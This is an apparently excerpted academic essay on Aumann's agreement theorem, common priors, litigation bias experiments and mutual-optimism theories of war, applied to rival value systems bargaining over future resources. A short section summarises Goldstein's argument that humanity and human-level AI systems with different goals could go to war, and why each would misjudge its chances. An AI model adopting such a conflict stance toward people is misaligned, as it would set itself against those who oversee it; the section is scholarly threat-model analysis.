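Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning from estimates to trades in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Their no-trade theorem assumes that people with a common prior have already made every trade that benefits them all, and that each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make some further trade, nobody can expect to gain from it, and risk-averse people will not make it. Intuitively, a buyer who is offered a share has reason to wonder what the seller knows.

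A similar argument applies when A and B both turn down a division because they would rather gamble. Suppose they have linear values and no contest costs, and someone proposes an even split. If both refuse, each must think its own chance of prevailing is above one half. If this is common knowledge, then A's chance must exceed one half in every group of possibilities that A might have learned about, and so in C as a whole. The same goes for B. But exactly one of them will prevail, so their chances in C must add up to one, and they cannot both exceed one half.

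This argument assumes less than Aumann's theorem. A and B don't have to reveal their estimates, only openly prefer the gamble. Political scientists dispute whether rivals on the brink of war ever meet this condition. Risk aversion strengthens the conclusion, since risk-averse rivals refuse an even split only if they put their own chances well above one half. Dov Samet, Yossi Feinberg and others proved a converse of the theorem: if A's and B's beliefs could not have come from any common prior, both would gladly take some bet even when each knows that the other wants it.

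### Why rivals may not believe each other

Aumann assumed that people who tell each other their estimates also trust each other. But A and B are bargaining, and each may get a larger share if the other thinks it is strong. Suppose that in the nine-state example the true state is 4, so B will prevail. A knows this after B's first announcement, and if it honestly said so, it would receive next to nothing. If it instead repeats 1/3, it will pass for a two-to-one favourite and can claim about 6,667 units. B therefore has no good reason to believe an announcement of 1/3, because a dishonest A that was certain to lose would make it too.

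Aaronson derived a consequence of the theory that few negotiators would recognise. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. She should then expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%. Similarly, if A tells B that it has an 80% chance of prevailing, A should expect B's new estimate of that chance to be 80% on average. If A expects B to keep its old estimate instead, then at least one of Aumann's assumptions is false of A and B, or A believes that it is.

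An honest side may also have a reason not to revise its estimate first. Tomasik described an "epistemic prisoner's dilemma" in which Alice thinks there are about 180 countries and Bob thinks there are about 210. If both move to the more accurate 195, they do well. But if only Bob moves and they act on the average of their views, that average falls to 187.5, so he may prefer to stay at 210. Tomasik thought two altruists should be able to solve this because they both want the right answer. But A and B each want a larger share. If both start at 70% and only A gives way, they reach agreement when A comes down to 30%, and B gets everything it asked for.

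Common knowledge is also a demanding condition. According to Hanson (2002), repeated announcements can eventually produce it in a finite world with fixed private information, because at some point nobody learns anything new from them. Rivals in a technological race keep making discoveries, so their private information does not stay fixed. However, exact common knowledge may not be necessary for people to nearly agree. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that if common knowledge nearly holds, by their formal definition, the estimates must be nearly equal.

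In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman found that Aumann's proof also assumes people commonly know which prior they share, that each of them updates by conditional probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman constructed cases in which all of this is true but not commonly known, and two people with a common prior openly disagree.

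The assumption about updating seems the most important for A and B. Suppose both are perfectly rational, but each suspects that the other's leaders would announce 70% whatever their evidence. Neither then learns anything from the other's announcement, so neither changes its estimate. Aumann had a similar idea when he suggested that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Psychologists have found that such suspicions are often justified, but even an unjustified one would keep A and B from agreeing.

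### The dispute over common priors

Most of the argument about Aumann's theorem concerns the common prior. Aumann took the idea from John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept this when they let people have different preferences without asking whether those preferences are correct. The standard theory of rational choice derives a person's probabilities in much the same way as their preferences, so Morris saw no clear reason to treat only preferences as personal. Morris also argued that an assumption which rules out public disagreement among apparently rational people will fail to explain a good deal of the world. Lederman's cases weaken this second argument, since scientists or jurors with a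 common prior could disagree in public if they lacked common knowledge of how the others reason.

The same dispute arose over war. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modelled two nations with different priors about which would eventually win a fight to the finish. In one of their examples, two countries watch a new weapon being used in another war and draw different lessons from it. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, replied that countries with a common prior can also draw different lessons. In their example there are six possible states, which both countries consider equally likely at first, and country A wins in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A's evidence has narrowed the possibilities to {2, 6} and B's to {2, 5, 6}, so A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2 while B puts A's at 1/3.

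Now both learn that state 6 is false. A becomes certain of victory, and B raises its estimate of A's chance to 1/2, so the sum of p_A and p_B increases from about 1.17 to 1.5. If the prize is 10,000 units and both have logarithmic utility, the least A will accept rises from 100 units to all 10,000, and the bargaining range closes even though B will now accept less. Shared news can therefore widen disagreement between rational rivals before they have talked. An honest exchange of estimates would remove the disagreement, because B must agree once A announces that it is certain.

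Fey and Ramsay also asked what a difference in priors could be if it isn't a difference in information, since education, culture and life experience are all information of a kind. They thought that explaining war by different priors was not much better than saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that they were trying to explain how two rational sides that disagree about who would win could still come to terms during a war, and that different priors were a useful way to study this.

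For the purposes of a deal, both sides may be right. If B's confidence comes from sixty years of experience that no one in B can put into words, it counts as information in Fey and Ramsay's sense, but A can't inspect it. Aaronson's bound suggests that A doesn't need to, because exchanging estimates would be enough, provided that A and B share a prior over all the lives each might have led and know that they share it.

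Aaronson argued that whatever caused two people's priors to differ, whether their friends or their kindergarten teachers, they presumably had the same prior before that influence. If we trace the differences back far enough, only their genes can explain them, and it seems odd to trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this thought into a formal argument. Hanson imagines an earlier standpoint from which a person does not yet know which priors nature will give to whom, and calls the person's beliefs at that point a pre-prior. To be consistent, the person's actual prior should be what they would get by starting from the pre-prior and learning which priors everyone received. In symbols, if q is person i's pre-prior and p₁, …, p_N are the priors that nature hands out, then for any event E

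q(E | p₁, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

Suppose that A received prior P and B received prior P′. A's probability for E is P(E), and it would have been P′(E) if nature had swapped the priors. If A thinks that E would be just as likely after the swap, the condition makes P(E) and P′(E) equal. So A can keep a different prior from B only if A believes that the chance of a swap depended on whether E is true. A must believe that its own prior tracks the truth, and that B's prior does so only to the extent that it happens to vary with A's.

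In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data, but one thinks the universe is finite and the other thinks it is infinite. They can't attribute their disagreement to genes for different temperaments, because the rules of inheritance treat the two alike and have nothing to do with the size of the universe. The argument doesn't require people to have the same pre-prior. If they disagree about where their priors came from, their priors may rationally differ.

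Tomasik concluded from this that two people with no clear reason to trust one person's brain over the other's should merge their priors, though not necessarily by averaging, and that by Aumann's theorem they will then reach the same estimates. He expected very rational agents of the future to have little trouble with factual disagreements and saw conflicts over values as more fundamental. He acknowledged that complete convergence is probably beyond present-day computing resources, that even some atheist Bayesians reject the demand that they converge, and that each side may have an incentive to deceive the other about its ability.

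Not everyone accepts the first step, that rational people with the same information must have the same beliefs. Hanson listed Morris and the economist Faruk Gul among those who don't find it compelling. He meant his argument to provide a new reason to accept it, but the argument leaves open what people should do when they find that their priors violate his condition. A participant in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, an online discussion, considers two AI systems with different priors. Each might reason that if it moved its prior towards the other's, the other would do the same by symmetry, and that both could then be better off by their own standards. That would be a bargain over beliefs, which seems no easier to arrange than a bargain over resources.

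But different priors need not lead to much disagreement. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the view that any outcome is possible once theorists drop the common prior. Ziv Hellman showed in *Almost Common Priors* (2013) that if two people's priors are close, by a suitable measure, any estimates that are common knowledge between them must also be close. Even a small gap between estimates could prevent rivals with linear values from agreeing on how to divide the future.

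### Priors about which values will prevail

People can usually ignore small differences in priors because evidence outweighs the priors. Suppose A treats a coin as if A had already seen it land heads once, and B as if B had already seen it land tails once. A starts with a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and B with 1/3. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, they are at 50.5% and 49.5%. With no tosses, they stay 33 percentage points apart.

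The question of which values will gain control of nearly all future resources is much closer to the case with no tosses, because it has never been settled before. History offers partial comparisons, but the forecast depends on which ones people choose. Early Christianity or the abolition of slavery would encourage a small movement, while the hundreds of sects that died out would not. Tomasik asked why animals fight when they could compare their strength and split the prize, and suggested that their estimates might become unreliable without feedback. Supporters of a value system get very little feedback on its chances of gaining control of nearly everything.

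People may expect their values to gain support with time and reflection. Tomasik thought it very likely that concern for animals would grow dramatically in the coming decades, and wrote that moral beliefs, unlike the stock market, do not follow a random walk. He therefore would not accept too little in return for an early compromise on wild-animal suffering. He may well be right about the trend, and a deep ecologist could see it in the same surveys and take it into account. But many people expect their values to win because they think those values are correct, which gives a rival no reason to expect the same.

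The effect can be large even if A and B agree about how the world works. Suppose both believe that whichever values are right have a 75% chance of prevailing, because people tend to see reason eventually. Each is 80% sure that its own values are the right ones and thinks that otherwise the other side's are. Each then puts its own chance at

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

The estimates add up to 1.3, so with linear values the two sides ask for 13,000 units between them. If they thought the right values were certain to prevail, each would put its chance at 80%, and even rivals with square-root utility would have no bargaining range. If they thought being right had no effect on which values prevail, each would put its chance at 50%. Belief in moral progress therefore makes a deal harder, at least when the parties disagree about what counts as progress.

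Tomasik hopes that factual disagreements will fade even as conflicts of value remain. That hope is less reassuring when the factual question is which values will prevail, because people's estimates depend on their moral views. Group membership reinforces the disagreement, since anyone in B who came to believe that careful reflection leads to A's values would have a reason to join A, leaving B mostly with people who don't believe it.

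Hanson's condition allows all of this. A's adherents need only think that they would have been less drawn to A's values if those values were wrong, while B's adherents would have been no less drawn to B's. Believers who trust a revelation think something like this, as do many philosophers who think they have followed the better argument. They have a real dispute with their rivals about where their beliefs came from, and neither side could settle it by letting the other inspect its laboratories or accounts.

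## Evidence that rivals overrate their own chances

People who expect their values to win because those values are right have an argument for that expectation, but experiments on lawsuits suggest that people favour their own side for much weaker reasons. Students randomly assigned to argue one side of a case tend to predict a better result for that side than their opponents do, even though both have read the same file.

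### An injury case from Texas

The best-known of these experiments use a real case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both knew that a judge had ruled on the same material, but not the award, which was $30,560. Each student predicted the award, with a small reward for accuracy, and the pair then had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award.

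The first version of the experiment, from 1993, had 160 participants. *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) reports that plaintiffs predicted an average award of $38,953 and defendants $24,426, a gap of $14,527. The students' estimates of what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement differed by about $17,700. Each side erred in its own favour by a similar amount, so the average of the two predictions was only about $1,100 above the real award.

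Pairs whose predictions were further apart settled less often, but this doesn't prove that the predictions were the cause, since stubborn people might both make one-sided predictions and turn down good offers. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same researchers therefore varied when students learned which side they were on. McAdams (1998) reports in *Experimental Law and Economics* that 28% of pairs failed to settle if they learned their side before reading the file, but only 6% if they learned it afterwards. Their predictions differed only if they knew their side while reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

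Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. As in the original, participants who knew their side before reading the case settled less often, and the one-sided way they weighed the legal arguments explained the whole difference. But the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, because their results largely agreed with the original ones. The direction of the bias seems more reliable than its size.

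In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias by asking some of their MBA students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 (35%) | 1 (4%) |

In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected their opponents to have it but not themselves. The exercise worked much better, though it included a warning that judges often disappoint people in the student's position. Some students may also have lowered their predictions because they thought the researchers wanted them to. A and B could try the exercise at little risk, since neither would have to show its list to the other, but the leaders of a movement may be less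 willing than students to write down why it might lose.

Even without bias, some rivals will be mutually optimistic. Among the students who listed their weaknesses, the plaintiff predicted a higher award than the defendant about as often as a lower one. Their errors no longer favoured their own side on average, but in many pairs both sides were still too hopeful by chance.

### When costs fail to produce a settlement

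In the 1995 and 1997 experiments, each student paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five-minute round that ended without agreement. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) gives the total as $25,000 each for a pair that never settled. If both parties are risk-neutral, some settlement is better for both than a ruling as long as the gap between their predictions is smaller than their combined remaining fees. The pairs that failed to settle in the 1997 experiment had an average gap of $41,800. A pair with that gap could have settled in the first round, when they could still save $50,000 in combined fees. After one failed round they could save only $40,000, so no settlement would have seemed better than a ruling to both of them. Rivals who wait for the other side to become realistic may therefore lose their chance of a deal, because agreeing can't recover the losses they have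 already taken.

Other results fit the theory less well. According to McAdams, varying legal costs in the 1993 experiment made no significant difference to how often students settled. In a simpler game, Linda Stanley and Don Coursey had also failed to find that higher costs led to more settlements. One explanation is that people care about fairness. Students' views of a fair settlement were a slightly better predictor of whether they would settle than their predictions of the award, and they may have judged fairness by the merits of the case, which legal costs do not change.

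If A and B behave in the same way, they may fail to agree even when the bargaining range is wide. With logarithmic utility, they have a surplus of 8,738 units even when each puts its own chance of prevailing at 70%. But if each thinks a 70% chance entitles it to 70% of the resources, both may reject an even split that is worth far more to them than the gamble.

### Why more information may not help

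In one of Stanley and Coursey's experiments, the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the trial. Players who could sample more chips beforehand settled more often, as one would expect if ignorance of the odds were the obstacle to settling. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), people negotiated under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Background information about the dispute made their views of a fair outcome more one-sided, and pairs with more one-sided views had longer strikes.

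Evidence about which values will prevail is much more like the long file, from which each side can choose what favors it, than like a red chip, which means the same to both sides. It includes the histories of religions and political movements, arguments about what people would want on reflection, and guesses about technology. A supporter of either A or B could find encouragement in all of it.

Experienced negotiators also choose evidence that suits them. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked representatives of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were comparable to their own. The answers showed a self-serving bias, which was related to failures to reach agreement. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so the negotiators may have answered strategically, or something else may have caused both the differing lists and the failures to agree.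 But supporters of a small movement have the same freedom to choose its historical precedents.

Confidence can also prevent agreement when bargainers have no file to misread. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, gave people either an easy or a hard task to change how well they thought they had done compared with others. Pairs then bargained over a sum that depended on their relative performance. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task, which had raised their confidence.

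### Lawyers' predictions

Litigators have more practice than students at predicting judges' decisions. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 litigators from 44 US states about a case they expected to go to trial within a year. Each named a minimum goal and estimated the chance of achieving it. According to Chao and colleagues, the median estimate was 70%, but only 56% of the lawyers achieved their goal.

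The two figures measure mutual optimism only indirectly, because opposing lawyers can both achieve modest goals in a settlement, and so their chances of success can add up to more than 100%. But 14 percentage points is a useful guess at how far experienced professionals overrate their chances. If A and B are equally strong and each makes an error of that size, both put their own chance at 64%. With logarithmic utility, this reduces their surplus from 9,800 units to about 9,270. With square-root utility, it falls from 4,900 to about 1,720, and with linear utility and no contest costs, they are 2,800 units short of a deal.

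Chao and colleagues also cite *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008), which studied 2,054 cases in which the parties rejected each other's settlement offers and went on to a decision. In 61.2% of them the plaintiff received no more than the defendant's last offer, and in 24.3% the defendant had to pay at least as much as the plaintiff's last offer. Chao and colleagues, who run a company that evaluates cases for litigants, treat this as evidence that parties misjudge what their cases are worth.

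The 61.2% figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and turns down $30,000. Leaving legal fees aside, this plaintiff will do worse than the offer 60% of the time, even though going to trial is worth $40,000 on average. The sample also leaves out everyone who settled. Even if lawyers as a group were unbiased, those who happened to overrate their case would be more likely to reject an offer and end up in the study. And a plaintiff may go to trial because of evidence that the defendant hasn't seen. Seabury and Talley (2003), in *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms*, note that legal scholars have used both unfounded optimism and private information to explain failed settlements, so we can't tell from a failed settlement alone which was responsible.

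### Wargames and the rewards of optimism

In 2006, Dominic Johnson of Princeton University and colleagues had 200 volunteers play national leaders in a computer wargame, according to a *New Scientist* article excerpted on Daily Kos. Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted, on average, that they would rank 60th, and those who avoided war had predicted 75th. The average rank among 200 players is about 100, so the players as a whole overrated themselves. Those who expected to do best also tended to do worst. However, the researchers did not experimentally vary the players' confidence, so a taste for fighting could explain both the high predictions and the attacks.

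In two laboratory studies of bargaining over a fixed gain, negotiators generally overestimated how much their opponents could concede, and the more optimistic ones got more profitable deals. Negotiators also got more profitable deals when the researchers made them optimistic by giving them misleading information. Optimism did not lead to more failed negotiations in either study.

These negotiators were optimistic about what the other side would accept. That is less dangerous to a deal than an inflated p_A, because it does not raise the minimum that anyone will accept. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since a movement that promotes people who demand a lot and usually get it could well end up with leaders who also overrate its chances of prevailing.

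Overconfidence may also have been useful in conflicts. Johnson and Fowler, in *The evolution of overconfidence*, discuss the suggestion that it increases ambition, persistence and the credibility of bluffs. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, used a computer model to show how it could benefit states at war. Johnson and Fowler predicted that overconfidence would be especially common when the prize is worth sufficiently more than the expected losses from competing for it. Control of nearly all future resources is an extreme example. For value systems with linear utility, it is also the prize for which the losses from a contest do least to keep the bargaining range open, so the people most likely to be overconfident may also be those for whom the least overconfidence is enough to rule out a deal.

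### What wars reveal about beliefs

The fact that two countries went to war doesn't show that each expected to do well. Inferring optimism from war is circular when the question is whether mutual optimism causes war, because it treats the war as evidence of its own supposed cause. Countries also fight because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, as Britain did in 1939, and the same inference would count those wars as evidence of optimism too.

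Judging beliefs by the result has a different problem, which is that a leader who correctly puts the chance of victory at 80% will still lose one war in five. Russia expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 and did not get one, which led some commentators to question Vladimir Putin's mental state. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, points out that most Western analysts had made the same forecast. By one widely used measure, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. Because people with no stake in Russian pride shared the forecast, its failure is poor evidence of a self-serving bias.

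Debs also describes how a strong and a weak country could both see a path to victory without either being biased. In his model they bargain twice, and neither knows the other's military ability or its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses of fighting. The strong country makes a harsh offer, hoping that its enemy will collapse in the first battle and spare it from ever making concessions. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive the battle and then find that its enemy lacks the will to go on. Debs applies this account to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945.

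Secret alliances could provide better evidence. A country with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than its rival thinks, which makes their estimates of the likely winner diverge, and historians may find the treaty in the archives even if the two never fight. But a link between such treaties and war would be evidence about the role of private information, and would be little evidence of whether leaders overrate their own chances.

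### Humans and advanced AI systems

A and B might also be humanity and a group of AI systems with different goals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that the two would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. He limits this argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because he thinks bargaining models are of little use for understanding conflicts between very unequal sides.

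One of his reasons is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Researchers often test a system by how many questions it answers correctly, but there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. Another reason is that the systems are hard to interpret. Their strategies emerge from training rather than from a programmer's instructions, so people have little insight into how a system would pursue its goals. Such a war would also have no precedent, and would probably involve new weapons and new kinds of target.

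Goldstein acknowledges that odds can be hard to estimate without producing disagreement. If humans and AI systems were equally ignorant, both might say 50%. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that the two sides may analyse information in very different ways and so reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Of his reasons, this seems the most troubling for a deal. Better measurement or trustworthy disclosure could help if AI systems know more about their own abilities than humans do, but neither would remove a disagreement about how to weigh the results.

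Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents. Leaders who think of them only as docile tools would in effect put the human chance of victory at 100% and demand all 10,000 units. This mistake differs from the bias in the Texas case because these leaders don't see that they have a rival, and listing the weaknesses in their own position might not correct it.

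### A single contest over the future

Litigators learn how their cases end and still seem to overrate their chances. Supporters of a value system get almost no such feedback, and they are also much more attached to their side. The students in the Texas case favoured their own side after reading about an accident that had happened to strangers, while someone in A or B may have built a life around the values in question. Such a person would probably be more biased than the students, but experiments with students cannot show by how much.

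Rivals also can't wait until they have read the file to learn which side they are on, the remedy that worked so well in the 1995 experiment. Babcock and colleagues observed that people in a real accident know from the outset whether they were the victim. Similarly, nearly everyone who studies the prospects of A and B will already prefer one of them.

On the other hand, governments and large movements can spend years on a forecast and consult people who don't share their values, while the students had to decide within one session. It is less clear whether organisations use these advantages well. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman suggest that groups and states are, if anything, more prone to overconfidence than individuals.

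Surveys could measure such beliefs more directly, but the usual questions don't measure how likely people think their side is to prevail. Suppose 70% of Americans and 70% of Chinese people expected their own country to lead in AI. That would not mean p_A and p_B were both 70%, because those people might think their country only slightly more likely to lead than the other. A country could also lead in AI for decades without gaining control of nearly all future resources. It would be better to ask the people who would negotiate a division how likely their side is to prevail without one, but they would have a reason to exaggerate.

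## Whether rational parties would refuse a deal out of mutual optimism

Bias can make two rivals overconfident, but it is less clear that two perfectly rational rivals would turn down a deal because each expects to win. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) writes that when Russia ordered a general mobilisation in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs finds it puzzling that rational countries could both be so optimistic. A country that sees its enemy eager to fight has reason to wonder whether the enemy knows something it doesn't.

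In 2007, Fey and Ramsay argued that this doubt should be enough to prevent the war. Slantchev and Tarar replied in 2011 that the argument works only if either side can stop a war that the other wants. If Fey and Ramsay are right, and their assumptions fit A and B, mutual optimism can prevent a deal only between rivals who reason badly or start from different priors.

### A game with two dice

Fey and Ramsay introduce their argument with a game. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both say yes, the higher number wins 1, the lower number loses 1 and a tie is worth 0. Each player then loses a further amount, less than 1/6, for playing. If either declines, both get 0.

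Suppose Alice rolls a 4. If Bob's number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, she has three chances in six of winning and two of losing, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the cost and wants to play. With a 3 she would expect to lose. Players who think only about their own die will therefore play with a 4, 5 or 6. If both roll a 5, each estimates a 2/3 chance of winning, and the two estimates add up to 4/3.

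However, Alice's decision matters only if Bob wants to play, and Bob wants to play only if he has at least a 4. With a 4 she can tie but never win, so she would do better to decline. Bob can work this out too, so neither will play with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out playing with a 5. That leaves only 6, and two players who both hold a 6 are certain to tie and pay the cost. So nobody plays, even though a player with a 6 who ignored this reasoning would expect to gain 5/6 before the cost.

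The dice stand for private evidence about strength, such as the quality of a country's troops or the reliability of its allies. Two countries with favourable evidence may each expect to win, but each should also realise that the other would only be willing to fight if its own evidence were favourable too.

### The theorem and its proof

Fey and Ramsay's theorem extends this reasoning to any private evidence about who would win. It assumes that the two sides have a common prior, learn rationally from their evidence and would both lose something by fighting. It also assumes that they fight only if both stand firm, and otherwise settle on terms that do not depend on which side chose to settle. Finally, it assumes that fighting is a public event, so when it happens both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

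Suppose that A and B fight in some set of possible states of the world, W. Whenever A fights, it must expect to do at least as well as it would by settling. If r_A is the share that A expects from the settlement, then p_A − c_A ≥ r_A, and likewise p_B − c_B ≥ r_B for B. Averaging both conditions over W and adding them gives

average of (p_A + p_B) − average of (c_A + c_B) ≥ average of (r_A + r_B)

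In a particular state, p_A and p_B may add up to more than one. But because fighting is public, each side can always tell whether the state is in W. Each side's estimates, averaged over W, must therefore equal its true average chance of winning there, and the two sides' true chances add up to one. The shares also add up to one. The condition becomes

1 − average of (c_A + c_B) ≥ 1

which is impossible if fighting costs anything. There can be no such set of states.

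In the running example, the contest itself takes nothing from A and B, but their aversion to risk has the same effect as if it did. With logarithmic utility, an even split is worth about 3.7 to each side, or 7.4 in total. If both openly turned down the split in some set of states, their expected utilities from the gamble, averaged over that set, would add up to only 4.

The no-trade theorem suggests that A and B should not both openly prefer the gamble to an even split. Fey and Ramsay's result is more general because it lets the settlement vary with the state of the world in any way, so the settlement can represent the outcome of almost any negotiation that A or B might start. Fey and Ramsay concluded that historians should reconsider wars usually attributed to optimism. In 1914, for instance, the German general Helmuth von Moltke wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger, which would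 make the war a commitment problem of the kind Powell described.

### Biased reasoners and different priors

The theorem also covers some people who reason badly. A leader's staff might report good news about the army and keep quiet about bad news. A rational leader would infer bad news from their silence, but an inattentive leader learns only from the reports. Fey and Ramsay proved that two inattentive leaders still would not fight out of mutual optimism, and neither would two leaders who ignore unpleasant facts, as long as their mistakes meet two conditions. The leaders must never rule out the truth, and for any two sets of possibilities that the evidence might leave a leader with, either the sets must not overlap or one must contain the other.

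A country can fail the second condition without seeming very irrational. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, everyone knows the world is in one of three states. The country would win in one, which has probability 3/7, and lose in the other two, which have probability 2/7 each. In each losing state, it correctly rules out the other losing state but fails to notice that it would have had better news if it were going to win, so it puts its chance of winning at 60%. Its rational opponent puts its own chance at 4/7, or about 57%. If each would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, both will openly refuse an even split.

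Fey and Ramsay also showed that, in their framework, biased reasoning from a common prior is equivalent to rational reasoning from different priors. Any game of one kind can be rewritten as a game of the other kind with the same incentives. They conceded that countries may go to war if their priors differ in certain ways.

The extension is therefore not very reassuring about A and B. The students who argued the Texas injury case had all read the same pages and still predicted different awards, so inattention to missing news does not obviously explain their disagreement. People who expect their values to win because those values are right may also have priors far enough apart to prevent a deal.

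### Settlements that one side can impose

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but think that Fey and Ramsay assumed peace in setting up their game. Suppose A and B both know that their odds are even and that each would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. If the prize is 10,000 units and both value units linearly, fighting is worth 2,500 units to each. If the available settlement gives A 8,000 units and B 2,000, B would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's game A can impose the settlement. Neither side is optimistic or short of information here, so the peace has nothing to do with their beliefs.

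Slantchev and Tarar (2010) point out in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* that in a world like that, the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents. They also show that beliefs make no difference in a version of the game with private information. Suppose B knows how strong it is and A does not. If B is going to settle, A gets the same settlement whether or not A chooses to fight, so A's choice matters only if B is going to fight. B fights only when the settlement is bad for B, which makes it good for A. So A should always settle, even if A is almost certain that B is weak.

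The result disappears if A gains anything by making B give way first. Suppose A gets 100 units more than in the settlement if B gives way, but 900 units less if both stand firm. A will then stand firm whenever it thinks the chance that B will do the same is below 10%. Sometimes B will stand firm anyway, and they will fight.

### Better terms at the risk of failure

Slantchev and Tarar use a standard model in which a settlement needs the consent of both sides to show how optimism leads to war. When the model is applied to A and B with linear values, B knows whether it is strong, with a chance p_h of prevailing, or weak, with a chance p_w. A believes that B is strong with probability q. A makes one offer, and if B refuses it, they fight.

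Suppose a strong B wins a fight with probability p_h = 0.7, a weak B wins with probability p_w = 0.3, and each side loses 0.05 of the prize by fighting. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 of the prize from a fight, so it accepts no less than 6,500 of the 10,000 units. A weak B accepts 2,500 or more. A therefore has two sensible offers, 2,500 and 6,500, because any other would either give away more than necessary or be certain to fail.

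| A offers B | Result for A if B is weak | Result for A if B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 units | Keeps 3,500 | Keeps 3,500 |
| 2,500 units | Keeps 7,500 | Fights, which is worth 2,500 |

The low offer gains A 4,000 units if B is weak, which is the difference between p_h and p_w. It loses A 1,000 units if B is strong, which is the sum of the two sides' costs. The low offer is therefore better on average if

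(1 − q)(p_h − p_w) > q(c_A + c_B)

This is the same as saying that q must be below a threshold k, where

k = (p_h − p_w) / (p_h − p_w + c_A + c_B)

With these numbers, k is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If A thinks that B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 5,000 units on average and the generous one is worth 3,500. A makes the low offer, and half the time B is strong and refuses. If A had known that B was strong, both would have preferred any division that gave B between 6,500 and 7,500 units to a fight. A knowingly risks a fight because the better terms it might get from a weak B make the risk worthwhile.

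A becomes bolder as the cost of fighting falls. If each side's cost falls to 0.01 of the prize, k rises to about 0.95. Risk aversion makes A less bold. In the next table, the contest costs nothing, as in the running example, and the loser is left with 1 unit.

| Utility of both sides | Least a strong B accepts (units) | Least a weak B accepts (units) | A makes the low offer if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below |
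|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 631 | 16 | 1% |
| Square root | 4,942 | 942 | 37% |
| Linear | 7,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

If A has logarithmic utility, it will almost always make the generous offer, because the low offer would let it keep only about 615 more units, while a strong B's refusal would leave it with a 70% chance of getting 1 unit. If A's values are linear, it will make the low offer unless it is certain that B is strong. Private information is therefore most dangerous for the value systems that already have the least room for disagreement.

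### Why weak parties claim to be strong

In the example with a threshold of 0.8, a weak B that convinced A it was strong would receive 6,500 units instead of 2,500. A strong B and a weak B would therefore both claim to be strong, so A learns nothing from the claim.

Slantchev and Tarar think this is why reasoning about bets does not carry over to war. In the dice game, a player with a 1 has no reason to pretend to want to play, because the other player might agree. Alice can therefore take Bob's willingness as a sign that he has a high number. But in a crisis, a weak country may threaten to fight in the hope that its opponent will offer it something to back down. Slantchev and Tarar compare the two situations to handshakes. Someone who holds out a hand to seal a bet must want the bet, but someone who holds out a hand when a handshake would start a war may only want to be offered something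 to withdraw it.

A strong side can show that it is strong only by doing something too dangerous for a weak side, such as taking a step that might start a war. Trying to correct a rival's optimism can therefore cause the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

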